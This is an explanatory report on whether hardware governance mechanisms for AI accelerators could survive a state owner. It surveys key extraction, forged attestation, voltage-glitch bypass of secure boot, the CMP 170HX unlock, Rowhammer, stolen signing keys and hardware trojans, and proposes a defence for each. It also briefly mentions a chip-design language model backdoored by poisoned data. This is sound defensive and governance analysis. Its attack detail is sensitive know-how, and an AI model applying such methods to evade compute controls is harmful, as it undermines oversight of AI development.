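This is weak evidence that the chips are secure, because outsiders have had little reason to try breaking them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) points out that even the H100 has no tamper-evident way to monitor its use, so there is no finished governance mechanism to break. It also notes that NVIDIA excludes advanced physical attacks from what its security features are meant to stop. An academic group would have to ruin several chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and an intelligence agency that had succeeded would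 keep quiet about it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited, and treats fitting it to AI accelerators at a reasonable price as an unsolved problem.

A public challenge with real governed chips, free samples and a large prize would be more informative, though it would not reproduce a state's budget or inside knowledge of the design. It would also have to run for long enough. The RP2350 still had no known break after the first month of Raspberry Pi's challenge.

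## Can the keys be extracted without opening the chip?

In 2025 and 2026, researchers extracted the keys that Intel and AMD server processors (CPUs) use to sign security reports, called attestations, and the processors still worked afterwards. Some teams needed less than $1,000 of equipment, and one needed only software. Nobody appears to have published a similar attack on an AI accelerator's own key. But a stolen CPU key was enough to make NVIDIA's attestations untrustworthy, because they depend partly on the CPU beside the GPU.

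Extracting the key is much more useful to an owner if the chip survives, because the owner can then use the chip for forbidden work and hide that work with forged reports. IOActive had to destroy the chip to read its antifuses.

### Which keys are worth stealing

The device's attestation key is the obvious target. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) pieces together how NVIDIA's H100 handles its keys, which the company documents only in outline. The manufacturer burns a unique identity key into fuses on each GPU, and only a small security processor can read it. The GPU signs its attestation reports with another key, derived from secrets in the silicon. A thief who obtained these keys could impersonate that one GPU.

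A licensing scheme might also use a secret key that every chip shares. This is simple to build, but the key that checks licences can also create them. Anyone who extracts it from one chip can write licences for every chip, much as pirates did with pay-TV cards.

The most valuable key is the one the authority uses to sign licences. A state that stole it by hacking or bribing the authority could license any chip indefinitely. The authority can split the key among several offices that must cooperate to sign. It also needs a way to replace the key after a theft, which is difficult if the chips hold the matching public key in permanent memory and the designer provided no spare.

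Manufacturers may also hold secret keys. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the vendor of a trusted execution environment knows either the attestation key or the secret from which the processor derives it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer at a blockchain company, speculates that a government could order a vendor to hand over such keys. Designers can avoid keeping a central list of private keys by having each chip generate its own and release only the public key.

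### Reading a key from power use

A chip uses slightly different amounts of power when it handles different data. Paul Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun showed in 1998 how to recover a key from these differences.

Suppose an attacker wants the key from a chip that encrypts data with AES, a widely used cipher. Early in the calculation, the chip combines one byte of the key with one byte of the input, which the attacker knows. It then looks up the result in a public table. In many chips, the power needed to store the value from the table rises with the number of 1s in its binary form.

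A byte can have any value from 0 to 255. If the key byte is 0, an input of 82 produces an answer with no 1s, and an input of 125 produces an answer with eight 1s. If the key byte is 1, an input of 82 produces six 1s, and an input of 125 produces only one. So if the chip uses more power on 125 than on 82, the key byte is more likely to be 0 than 1.

One pair of measurements is weak evidence, because everything else on the chip uses power too. The attacker records thousands of encryptions, predicts the number of 1s in each under each of the 256 guesses for a key byte, and calculates how well each set of predictions correlates with the measured power. The correlation for the right guess should be clearly higher than the others. The attacker repeats this for every byte, so a 16-byte key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, whereas trying every possible key would take 2^128.

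The number of measurements depends on how strong the correlation is. With *N* measurements, chance alone produces correlations of about 1/√*N*. If the true correlation is *ρ* and the attacker wants it to be five times larger than the chance level, then

*N* ≈ 25/*ρ*²

The attacker needs about 25 divided by the square of the correlation, which is about 2,500 measurements for a correlation of 0.1 and about 250,000 for a correlation of 0.01. Only the 25 depends on how confident the attacker wants to be.

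An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, and the resulting noise can obscure the faint signal of its security processor. The owner can reduce this noise by leaving the arithmetic circuits idle, or by holding a small coil over the security processor to pick up its radio emissions. When the correlation between the signal and the measurements is weak, halving the noise roughly doubles the correlation and cuts the number of measurements needed to a quarter. Related methods also work on signature keys, although these go through different arithmetic from AES keys.

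The chip is unlikely to detect power analysis. Its sensors respond to disturbances such as a voltage glitch or a stopped clock, whereas power analysis only requires measuring the power supply, which belongs to the owner.

Designers can use masking, which splits each secret value into random pieces and calculates with them separately. One piece alone reveals nothing, so the attacker has to combine leaks from all of them. With two pieces, the useful correlation falls from about *ρ* to about *ρ*², and with three to about *ρ*³. A key that took 2,500 measurements without masking would take roughly 250,000 with two pieces and 25 million with three. The encryption code that survived Raspberry Pi's second challenge uses masking among other defences. Masking helps less on a chip with little electrical noise, and a design mistake that lets the pieces mix inside the circuit can remove the protection.

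Unlike a payment card, a governed chip does not need to sign reports often, so a limit on its signing rate is another defence. An attacker could collect 250,000 measurements in 42 minutes at 100 signatures a second, but would need more than 28 years if the hardware allowed only one signature an hour. The limit would have to survive restarts, and it would not help against an attack that needs only one signature.

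### Tapping the memory

Server processors keep most of their data in memory modules that plug into the motherboard, where an owner can easily reach the wires. A processor with a trusted execution environment encrypts protected data before sending it to those modules.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that spied on a program without decrypting its data. The processor did not encrypt memory addresses, so the attackers could see which parts of memory the program was using. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) cites earlier work that put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 cost far less and exploited the encrypted data itself.

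The attacks succeeded because of how Intel and AMD encrypt memory. If a server processor writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted versions are identical, so an observer who cannot read a value can still recognise it when it appears again. Each attack used a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. The wiring slab inside an accelerator is also called an interposer, but it is a different component.

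WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded memory traffic without altering it. The team slowed the memory of an Intel server so that an old logic analyser, which records digital signals, could keep up. According to Keysight, they wrote known values to memory and built a dictionary matching each value to its encrypted form. They used this to recover the key that signs attestation reports for SGX, Intel's system for protecting parts of a program. With the key, they forged reports that were indistinguishable from real ones. The board cost less than $1,000 using second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and the attack took under 45 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. The team used a forged report to join the test version of Secret Network, a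 blockchain service, and received the secret its encryption depended on.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, also interfered with the memory. Its board behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls. This lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, according to The Hacker News (2025). The same researchers had carried out a similar attack in 2024 by making memory modules misreport their size. Intel and AMD added software fixes, but the new board bypassed them. According to KU Leuven, the board costs less than €50, works on servers from both companies and leaves no trace. The university suggests that maintenance staff or a government surveillance programme could install it.

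WireTap and Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended the listening attack to DDR5, which current servers use. Chuang and colleagues built the equipment for TEE.fail for under $1,000 with tweezers, simple soldering irons and second-hand parts. They could watch only one of the server's 16 memory channels, so they changed the operating system to put the data they wanted there. An attacker therefore needs control of the server's software as well as access to its hardware, but a state has both in its own data centre. The attack takes three minutes according to *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025), and about 15 according to the overview of blockchain systems.

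The team took the key from a single signing operation. To make a signature in the scheme Intel uses, a processor picks a secret random number *k*. It works through *k* a few bits at a time and for each group of bits fetches an entry from a table in memory. The researchers could not read the table, but they could recognise which encrypted entry the processor had fetched, and so they learned *k*. The private key *d* then follows from simple arithmetic:

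*d* = (*sk* − *h*)/*r*

Here *r* and *s* are the two halves of the published signature, *h* is a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the signed message, and the calculation is modulo a large public number.

An Intel processor uses this key to certify the keys that sign its reports. With it, the team could sign false reports for both SGX and TDX, Intel's newer system for protecting whole virtual machines. The machines were fully updated, and Intel's status check rated them as trusted. One forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level.

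AMD's processors did better at protecting their own attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from an ordinary cryptographic program inside an AMD-protected virtual machine, but did not report obtaining the processor's attestation key. Intel's attestation software works in main memory, where an attacker can observe it, while AMD's runs on a separate secure processor inside the chip. A governed chip should follow AMD's approach and do all its signing in on-die memory.

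AI accelerators are also harder to attack with a cheap board, because their high-bandwidth memory sits inside the package and has no slot for one. Sources disagree about whether that memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's Blackwell generation encrypts it, while *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) states that even Blackwell only restricts which code can read it. If *CloakLM* is right, a laboratory that opened the package and reached the memory wiring could read the data.

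### How a CPU key discredited a GPU

The TEE.fail team also defeated NVIDIA's attestation, and did so without taking a key from a GPU.

NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts traffic between the GPU and CPU and keeps the operator out of the GPU's protected memory. The mode requires a CPU with its own trusted execution environment. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running protected workloads, calls the CPU the "attestation trust anchor". On a Blackwell system with an Intel processor, a remote user checks signed reports from both the CPU and the GPU, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

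The GPU's report shows only that a genuine GPU somewhere is in the right mode. The remote user relies on the CPU's report to know which software requested the GPU's report and whether that software is using that GPU. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they could use a report from a GPU in any computer. They presented one from a different computer as their own, and two applications accepted it while the workloads ran without any protection.

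This would be serious for a scheme that relied on CPU software to report what each GPU was doing. A state with 10,000 governed GPUs could leave them all intact, forge the CPU reports, and describe a secret training run as weather forecasting. The number of chips would be harder to fake, because each GPU signs with its own key and one borrowed GPU cannot produce the signatures of 10,000. The safest arrangement is for each GPU to measure its own work and sign the result, so that the CPU only relays it.

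### "Out of scope"

Intel and AMD did not dispute the results. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel maintains its earlier position that attacks of this kind are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. NVIDIA's threat model is slightly broader. It covers attackers who watch the link between CPU and GPU or physically remove the GPU but, according to Gu and colleagues, excludes opening the package to probe the wiring or memory.

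This position is reasonable for the product the companies sell. A bank that rents a server wants protection from other customers and from dishonest administrators with remote access, and relies on the cloud provider's guards to prevent physical tampering. Schneier, however, argues that physical access is "exactly the threat model" secure enclaves should address. His standard is the relevant one for a governed chip in a state's own data centre.

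Blockchain services had the same problem, because many let anyone join with a machine that passed attestation. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response to the attacks either already controlled who could join or started to. Several newer schemes try to prove who has custody of a processor. In Sakurai's, an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of every processor it keeps in a secure building. A remote user checks the certificate along with the usual attestation report, which adds about five milliseconds. Intel has proposed a similar scheme in which a platform's owner endorses the platform.

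These schemes explicitly assume that the organisation protects its machines, so they would help a treaty body that kept the chips in a building it guarded. They would not help if the suspected state held the chips, because it could sign valid certificates for machines it had already tampered with.

### A root key taken by software

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, Shen and Qin extracted the root secret behind attestation on Milan, AMD's third generation of EPYC server processors. They did not need to solder anything, but they had full control of the server's software and could replace its firmware, as any owner can.

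AMD had designed Milan to survive flaws in old firmware. Fuses on the die hold a secret seed, from which the chip calculates a different signing key for each firmware version. In simplified form, the secrets make a chain:

*K*₂₅₅ = root seed, and *K*ᵥ₋₁ = hash(*K*ᵥ)

A hash is easy to calculate forwards and practically impossible to reverse. Firmware at version 5 receives *K*₅ and can hash it to get the secrets for older versions, but it cannot work backwards to *K*₆. Someone who breaks version 5 therefore cannot sign reports as version 6. Only the start-up code built permanently into the chip should handle the seed.

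Shen and Qin began with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 with little detail. Milan's secure processor checked a signature on the encrypted firmware but did not check the decrypted firmware. Shen and Qin could turn properly signed firmware into something that ran their own code by manipulating the decryption key. That key's protection depended on a secret that is identical in every Milan chip. They could run code only at the oldest firmware version, which should have confined them to the bottom of the chain.

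The start-up code blocks all later software from reading the seed in the fuses, but that software could still write to them. The researchers found two ways to exploit this. One was to write the fingerprint of their own public key into an unused field, after which the chip accepted their key in place of AMD's. They could then sign firmware labeled version 255, and the chip gave that firmware the root seed.

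The other way was to recover the seed one bit at a time. Each bit is stored in a fuse, which can change from 0 to 1 but not back. If writing a 1 to the fuse changes the key the chip derives after a restart, the bit was a 0. Otherwise, it was already a 1. AMD had designed error checks that could have interfered with this but left them switched off.

An owner who has the seed can forge reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a vulnerability that was already public. That argument seems weak, since the chain was meant to limit the damage from known vulnerabilities. Shen and Qin demonstrated the full attack only on Milan, and later EPYC generations check the decrypted firmware, which blocks this entry point.

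Each Milan processor has its own seed, but that would hardly slow a state down. The attack is a class break, because a program can carry it out across a whole data centre overnight.

### Which repairs would work

With fresh encryption, the processor would mix a changing value into each write, so an observer could not recognise repeated data. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did this, but it covered only 512 megabytes of memory, while the server version had to cover a terabyte. Sakurai considers it unrealistic to expect a robust hardware fix for server processors soon. The task is easier for a governed chip, because its licence check and signing code might need only a few hundred kilobytes. The designer can keep this on the die, or use fresh encryption for it with little overhead. Fresh encryption alone does not stop someone from replaying old memory contents, as Battering RAM does,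 so the chip would also have to check that what it reads is what it last wrote.

Unique keys limit the damage from attacks that take time on each chip. By contrast, all the machines that ran Secret Network shared one master key, and Chuang and colleagues obtained it by attacking a single machine. They did not need Intel's attestation key. A governed chip should share no secrets with other chips, even secrets that seem minor, such as the firmware key common to all Milan processors.

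Revocation means telling everyone to stop trusting a key. It works quickly once someone knows that the key has been stolen. Sakurai proposes letting organisations revoke their own machines because waiting for the manufacturer takes longer. But a state acting covertly would not announce a theft, and its forged reports would look genuine. Checking whether one key is in use at two places would not help much either, because the state could stop the real chip from reporting and send reports only from the fake.

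Revocation also can't separate honest owners from dishonest ones after a class break, such as a flaw that exposes the keys of every chip in a generation. The authority could reject all reports from those chips and lose its ability to monitor their owners, or it could keep accepting reports that anyone might have forged. A sensible treaty would settle in advance what happens in that case, perhaps by requiring inspectors to visit until the owner replaced the chips.

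Binding the CPU to the GPU is meant to prevent borrowed reports. *PRA-TLS* (2026) shows one way to detect borrowing between machines. Two protected programs on the same processor derive the same secret from the hardware. One encrypts a random number and the other tries to decrypt it, but decryption fails if the report came from another machine. According to VentureBeat, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack encrypts every link among its GPUs and CPUs, which partly protects the connections.

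Both measures make a relay harder, but neither can undo the theft of a CPU's identity. An attacker who has extracted a CPU's secrets can run a counterfeit of its protected program, which would derive the right values and pass the test. The link would still be encrypted, but it would lead to a counterfeit CPU. Binding therefore helps against an attacker who only redirects messages, but is much less useful against one who has already carried out TEE.fail.

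### Licences without secrets

The best protection for a secret key is to leave it off the chip. Petrie's licensed chip checks licences with only the authority's public key, so power analysis of the check or a tap on the memory would reveal only that key, which is already public. Some designs repeat the public-key check in many places across the die.

But the chip must reject substitute keys, unlike the Milan processor, which accepted one. The public key and the chip's identifier both need protection against overwriting, including by the manufacturer's own firmware after the chip leaves the factory. An owner could also leave the key alone and try to make the chip skip the check, for example by fault injection.

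Attestation works only if the chip contains something that its owner cannot copy. An authority sends the chip a random challenge and expects an answer that only that chip could give. If everything in the chip were public, the owner could copy it all to an ordinary computer, which would give the same answer. A physically unclonable function, which derives a secret from random manufacturing differences, avoids storing the key while the power is off, but the chip still has to produce the key and use it when it signs.

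An authority can get some of the same information from licences alone. If each licence allows a fixed amount of computation and the chip cannot run without one, the authority can work out the most computation the chip could have done from the number of licences it issued. It would not know where the chip was or what it had computed. But the limit would hold even if the owner had stolen every attestation key in the data centre, provided that the chips still enforced their licences.

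## Can the check be skipped or the firmware replaced?

An owner who cannot forge a licence can try to stop the chip from checking for one. Hobbyists did something similar in 2026, when they removed the limits from an NVIDIA mining card built on the same die as the A100, a data-centre AI accelerator launched in 2020. Some used only software, and one used a circuit board that cost about $10. None of them had to open the die.

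### From power-on to the licence check

Secure boot is a chain in which each piece of code checks the next one before running it. In AMD's EPYC server processors, the chain starts on a small security processor inside the chip. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, describe these steps:

1. The security processor runs code from its boot ROM, a read-only memory that the factory fixes in the silicon. Nobody can change it afterwards.
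2. The boot ROM loads AMD's public key from a flash memory chip on the motherboard. The owner can rewrite that flash chip, so the boot ROM calculates the key's hash and compares it with a copy of its own.
3. The boot ROM uses the key to check the signature on the security processor's operating system, and then starts it.
4. The operating system checks and loads the firmware that signs attestation reports.

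A licence check would fit most naturally into the firmware that loads in step 4, where the manufacturer could still update it. But an owner who gets a substitute key past step 2 can replace everything that loads later, including the check. Putting the check in the boot ROM would protect it from replacement, but any bug in it would then last as long as the chip.

### Old firmware with a genuine signature

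A signature shows who approved the firmware, and it normally stays valid for ever. Suppose version 6 of a governed chip's firmware has a flaw that lets the owner avoid the licence check, and version 7 fixes it. Without rollback protection, the owner can reinstall version 6.

A chip with rollback protection stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and its start-up code rejects any firmware with a lower number. If the chip keeps the minimum in its few spare fuses, the manufacturer has to save them for security fixes. The chip should raise the minimum only after the new version has started properly, because otherwise a failed update could leave it with no firmware it accepts. An owner might try to block the chip from writing the new minimum, as payphone users did with sticky tape, so the firmware should read the number back before doing any other work.

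Software that removes a restriction is hard to withdraw once released, as NVIDIA learned in 2021. That February it launched a gaming card, the RTX 3060, that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The company said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. In March NVIDIA released a test driver containing internal code that removed the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and the cards it had sold still accepted them. In May it introduced a revised card that needed newer drivers. Mining programs then bypassed the limit by other means, recovering about 70% of full speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022.

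The version-specific signing keys on AMD's newer EPYC processors let a remote user refuse to trust old firmware, but they do not stop the chip from running it. That is enough for attestation. A licensing scheme, however, needs the chip itself to refuse to run old firmware, because an owner evading the licence does not care whether anyone trusts the chip's reports.

### When a correct check gives the wrong answer

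Even bug-free start-up code can accept forged firmware. At the end of a signature check, the processor compares two values and takes one path if they match and another if they don't. A very short drop in voltage at that moment can make it skip an instruction or misread a value, and so take the wrong path. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the most common physical attack on secure boot combines altered firmware with a voltage fault during the signature check.

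Buhren, Krachenfels and two colleagues at the Technical University of Berlin used such a fault on AMD's boot ROM. They needed a $30 microcontroller, a $12 device for rewriting flash memory and access to the motherboard. Their equipment disturbed the voltage while the boot ROM was checking the public key in step 2. If an attempt failed, the equipment reset the processor and tried again about three seconds later.

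Nearly every attempt failed. With tuned settings on a third-generation EPYC, six out of 4,653 succeeded. But the equipment could run unattended, and a success took on average from 13.5 minutes on the first generation to 46.5 minutes on the third. The team prepared one system in under four hours. Once the processor accepted their key, they could run their own code on it and extract the secrets from which its attestation keys are derived. On the third generation, they could then sign as though the processor were running any firmware version they chose. Shen and Qin later extracted the same kind of secret from that generation with software alone.

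AMD could not repair this with a firmware update, because the boot ROM runs before any firmware does. Other manufacturers have had the same problem. NCC Group's *There's a hole in your SoC* describes a fault that makes the boot ROM of a MediaTek mobile processor skip its signature check.

Repeating the check is a simple defence. If a fault defeats one check with probability *p*, and the attacker has to defeat *n* independent checks during one start-up, the expected number of attempts is

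1/*p*ⁿ

At the Berlin team's success rate on the third generation, with one attempt about every three seconds, a single check would last about 40 minutes, close to the measured average. Two checks would last about 22 days, and three about 46 years. Twenty-two days would not deter a state, which could attach $42 of equipment to each of 10,000 servers, for $420,000 in total, and attack them all at once.

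Three checks might not last 46 years either, because they are rarely independent. A single fault can defeat all three if it corrupts a value they all read or skips the whole sequence. The checks should therefore use different code and circuits. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests going further and running the same instructions on three processors from different manufacturers, which would then vote on what to do.

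A random delay before the check makes the right moment to attack harder to find. On the third-generation EPYC, the tuned attack varied its timing over only 50 nanoseconds. A random delay of up to a millisecond would make the range to search about 20,000 times as wide. The attacker might get around this by watching the chip's power use for signs that the check had begun.

The chip can also include sensors that shut it down when they detect a glitch. NVIDIA has applied for a patent on a version in which separately powered parts of the chip monitor each other's voltage. Buhren and Krachenfels find the idea promising, but warn that any given detector might miss some harmful glitches, as the RP2350's sensors did. They see little benefit in encrypting the processor's commands to its voltage regulator, since an owner could replace the regulator. Moving the regulator onto the chip would not stop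 faults caused by electromagnetic pulses.

They also propose limiting the damage from a successful fault by having the boot ROM derive the attestation secrets from a hash of the firmware. AMD's secrets depend on the version number written on the firmware, which the attacker can change. With a hash, altered firmware would receive different secrets, which nobody would trust. However, even a minor update would change the chip's attestation key. For a governed chip, this would protect the reports but not the licence check, since the altered firmware would still run.

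An attacker can also leave the signature check alone and give the security processor false information. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) redirected messages between parts of an AMD processor so that its security processor set up the memory protection incorrectly. The attack needed only software and could also forge attestation reports.

### A mining card becomes an AI accelerator

NVIDIA's CMP 170HX is the closest public precedent for an owner breaking a governed AI chip. The company introduced the card in 2021 for mining cryptocurrency. It has the same die as the A100, but NVIDIA restricted its arithmetic and left only 8 or 10 gigabytes (GB) of its memory accessible. The cards lost their main purpose when Ethereum mining ended in 2022. Demand for cheap hardware to run AI models later gave people a reason to remove the restrictions.

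The software attack exploited a flaw in NVIDIA's signed code. Krohn (2026) explains in *FACEB13D exploit* that NVIDIA shipped a production version and a test version of each firmware file. Weak encryption on the test files revealed repeated patterns, which helped the hackers guess the key, a rearrangement of a widely used constant. They could then read the code, find an overflow bug and use it to run their own instructions. This gave them 64 GB of memory and, by their account, the card's full computing power.

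This was a class break, because other owners could use the same software without special equipment. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* put the price of a card at $250. After an unlocking tool became available, second-hand prices passed $1,000, according to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000*.

Some restrictions remained for a while after the cards were unlocked. A user who tested eight unlocked cards in July 2026 reported in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, on NVIDIA's developer forum, that 8-bit integer calculations were still 3.7 times slower than 16-bit ones. On an A100, the 8-bit calculations are twice as fast as the 16-bit ones. The cards' connection to the rest of the computer was also very slow, which would matter a great deal when training a model across thousands of them.

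In November a hardware researcher used a voltage fault to remove more of the limits. *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* (Kate, 2026) reports that a fault on the die lets the owner choose which fuses to blow. This unlocked 80 GB of memory, the fast links between cards and more processing cores than NVIDIA enables on the A100 itself. The circuit board for the attack cost $8 to $10, and nine of the ten cards reached the full 80 GB, according to *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong, 2026), though a mistake can destroy a card. Kate found the unlocked cards about 1.2 times as fast as an ordinary A100, but only in a single benchmark, according to TechRadar's headline on *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* (Amir, 2026). Other owners have repeated the unlock with a Raspberry Pi Pico 2, which uses the RP2350, according to *NVIDIA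 CMP 170HX* (Popular AI, 2026).

The fault attack on AMD's boot ROM has to succeed again at every restart, because the boot ROM repeats its check. A blown fuse is permanent. Someone has to modify each mining card individually, but only once, and the card then keeps its new abilities without extra equipment.

NVIDIA did not design the mining card to withstand a state, and had little reason to spend much on protecting it. A governed chip could use its fuses more carefully, so that blowing another fuse can only add a restriction. Kate also lists a fault in which the chip reads all its fuses as zero, which on some designs might erase the minimum firmware version. A designer can store every bit together with its opposite, so that the chip detects an all-zero reading as an error and does not start.

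### Flipping bits in the GPU's memory

Secure boot checks the firmware as it loads, but an attacker might alter code or data afterwards. The Rowhammer attack does this with software alone. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and rapidly and repeatedly reading one row of cells can make charge leak from the rows beside it until some of their bits flip.

The 2026 attacks on GPUs used these flips to corrupt the tables that control which memory a program can reach. In April, three teams showed that an ordinary program could take over the whole computer this way. Two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, worked only if a protection that limits the GPU's access to the main processor's memory was switched off, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) worked with that protection on, but needed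 the GPU's error correction to be off.

NVIDIA had recommended error correction as the main defence, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (*GPUThor*, 2026) defeated it on an RTX A6000 workstation card. Their access pattern caused far more bit flips than earlier patterns, including some double and triple flips that the error correction could not repair. They took about four days to find useful weak cells, and the attack then gained control of the GPU's memory in under two minutes.

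All the GPUs affected by these attacks use GDDR6, a type of memory that sits in separate chips around the processor. The GPUThor pattern worked on four workstation models, but caused no bit flips on several other GDDR6 cards, a card with the related GDDR6X memory, or the A30, a data-centre GPU with stacked memory. *GPUHammer* (2025) had also found none on the A100 after hammering each tested section of memory for 30 hours.

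Nobody appears to have published a successful Rowhammer attack on a data-centre GPU with stacked memory, but such memory may still be vulnerable. In 2023 Olgun and colleagues flipped bits in stacked memory on a test board that gave them direct control of the memory. NVIDIA's security notice suggests that its Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected.

Rowhammer mainly threatens a GPU's owner, because a customer who rents time on the GPU could use the attack to steal model weights. A state that owns governed chips already controls the computers around them, so it would gain little from Rowhammer unless the governance firmware kept its code or usage counter in the GPU's main memory. The chip's designer can prevent such an attack by keeping both on the die.

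### A genuine signature on the wrong firmware

A state would not need any of these attacks if it could get its own firmware signed. With the manufacturer's private signing key, it could sign firmware that never checks for a licence, and every chip that trusted the key would accept the firmware.

Hackers have stolen keys of this kind. In 2022 the group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and demanded that it remove the limit on cryptocurrency mining from its graphics cards. The group also leaked two expired NVIDIA certificates for signing Windows drivers. Windows still accepted them, and criminals used them to sign malware. In 2023 another group stole private keys from the computer maker MSI, including keys for Intel's secure boot system on 116 products. The fingerprint of a secure boot key is fixed in the hardware when the computer is made, so MSI could not replace the keys on machines it had already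 sold.

An insider may be able to misuse the signing process without taking the key. Manufacturers sign test versions of firmware with some of the normal checks removed, and an insider could slip one into the queue for production signatures. NVIDIA's mining driver shows that a company can release such code by accident. A government could also order a manufacturer in its territory to sign firmware for it.

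The manufacturer can keep the key in a dedicated security module and require several employees to approve each signature. This does not help if the manufacturer itself is dishonest or under orders. The chip could instead require separate signatures from several organisations, such as the manufacturer, the regulator and other parties to a treaty. It could also require every signed version to appear in a public log, where outsiders might notice an unannounced one. The boot ROM would still have to enforce both rules, and a well-timed fault might make it skip them.

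### If the owner refuses the patch

These attacks differ in how much work a state must repeat on each chip and in whether anyone can repair chips already in use.

| Attack | Work on each chip | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fault in AMD's boot ROM | Attach equipment; repeat the fault at each restart | New silicon |
| Fault that blows fuses on the A100 die | Attach equipment once | Probably new silicon |
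| Bug in signed firmware | None beyond running a program (class break) | Update, plus rollback protection |
| Signed firmware without the check | None beyond installing it (class break) | Update, plus rollback protection |
| Stolen signing key | None beyond installing firmware (class break) | New key, if the chip can accept one |
| Rowhammer on GDDR6 | Run a program that finds the weak cells | Partial; better memory in new products |

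Fixing the class breaks requires the owner's cooperation. Most customers install security updates to protect themselves, but the owner of a governed chip may prefer to keep the flaw. Rollback protection does not force the owner to update, because the minimum version number goes up only after the new firmware is installed.

Expiring licences give the regulator some leverage over owners who don't update their firmware, because it could issue all new licences in a form that only the updated version accepts. Under Petrie's sample licence, a busy chip still running the old version would stop in less than six days, unless the owner had stockpiled licences.

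This works only until the owner learns how to exploit the flaw, after which the owner no longer needs licences. The update may reveal the flaw, because engineers can compare the old and new firmware. Encrypting the firmware slows them down, but the Berlin team used its voltage fault to decrypt AMD's. A state could therefore take its chips offline when an update appeared, study the update, and resume using them once it had found the flaw.

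In treaty verification, other states could at least detect a refusal to update the firmware, because each chip's attestation report would include its firmware version. If the attestation key was still secret, they could treat a missed deadline as a violation. The deadline would not restrain a state that is openly breaking the treaty.

A state might also refuse an update for a legitimate reason, since anyone who can sign one can probably disable its data centres. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes that chips accept an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. This would reassure the owner but slow urgent repairs, especially if the owner's government had a veto.

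## Can the chip be corrupted or faked before it arrives?

A state can attack a governed chip before it arrives. If its agents can reach the design files or the factory, they can build in a weakness that every chip of that model shares. In 2026 researchers showed that swapping two tiny circuits in a processor's design could switch off its access controls, and that the best inspection method they had could not detect the swap. A state can also replace approved parts with unapproved ones, or exploit a treaty that lets it help make the chips.

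### Where a trojan can enter

A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. Most trojans have a trigger, which detects a rare event, and a payload, which does the damage. In a governed chip, the trigger might detect a particular serial number in a licence file, and the payload might send a signal that keeps the arithmetic circuits running. The chip would enforce its licences normally until its owner supplied that number.

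Engineers describe a new chip in a specialised programming language, often adding blocks of circuitry from other companies. Software turns the description into a layout, a file that gives the position of every transistor and wire. A dishonest employee, a supplier, a corrupted design tool or a language model that writes chip designs could add a trojan at this stage. In their 2026 review of multi-die chips, Knechtel and colleagues describe work in which poisoned training data made a model produce trojans when a request contained certain rare words.

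Most chip designers then send the layout to another company's factory, which uses it to make masks, the stencils that print each layer of the circuit. The same masks print every chip, so one altered file can put a trojan in a whole production run, a class break that no firmware update can remove. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026), one person with access to the files could be enough. That person might work at the factory or intercept the files on the way there.

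Packaging is another stage at which a chip could be corrupted, because the dies inside one package may come from several companies. A malicious die could spy on the others or impersonate them. A separate security die is little help if an untrustworthy factory made it.

Manufacturers test every chip, but they are looking for accidental defects. If a trojan is triggered only by one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tried a billion numbers a second might need 585 years to find that number. Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues explain in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* that measuring a chip's power use is unreliable too, because ordinary variation between chips can hide a small trojan's effect. Comparing the chip with a reference chip works only if the reference is clean, and the reference probably came from the same factory.

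### Comparing a chip with its layout

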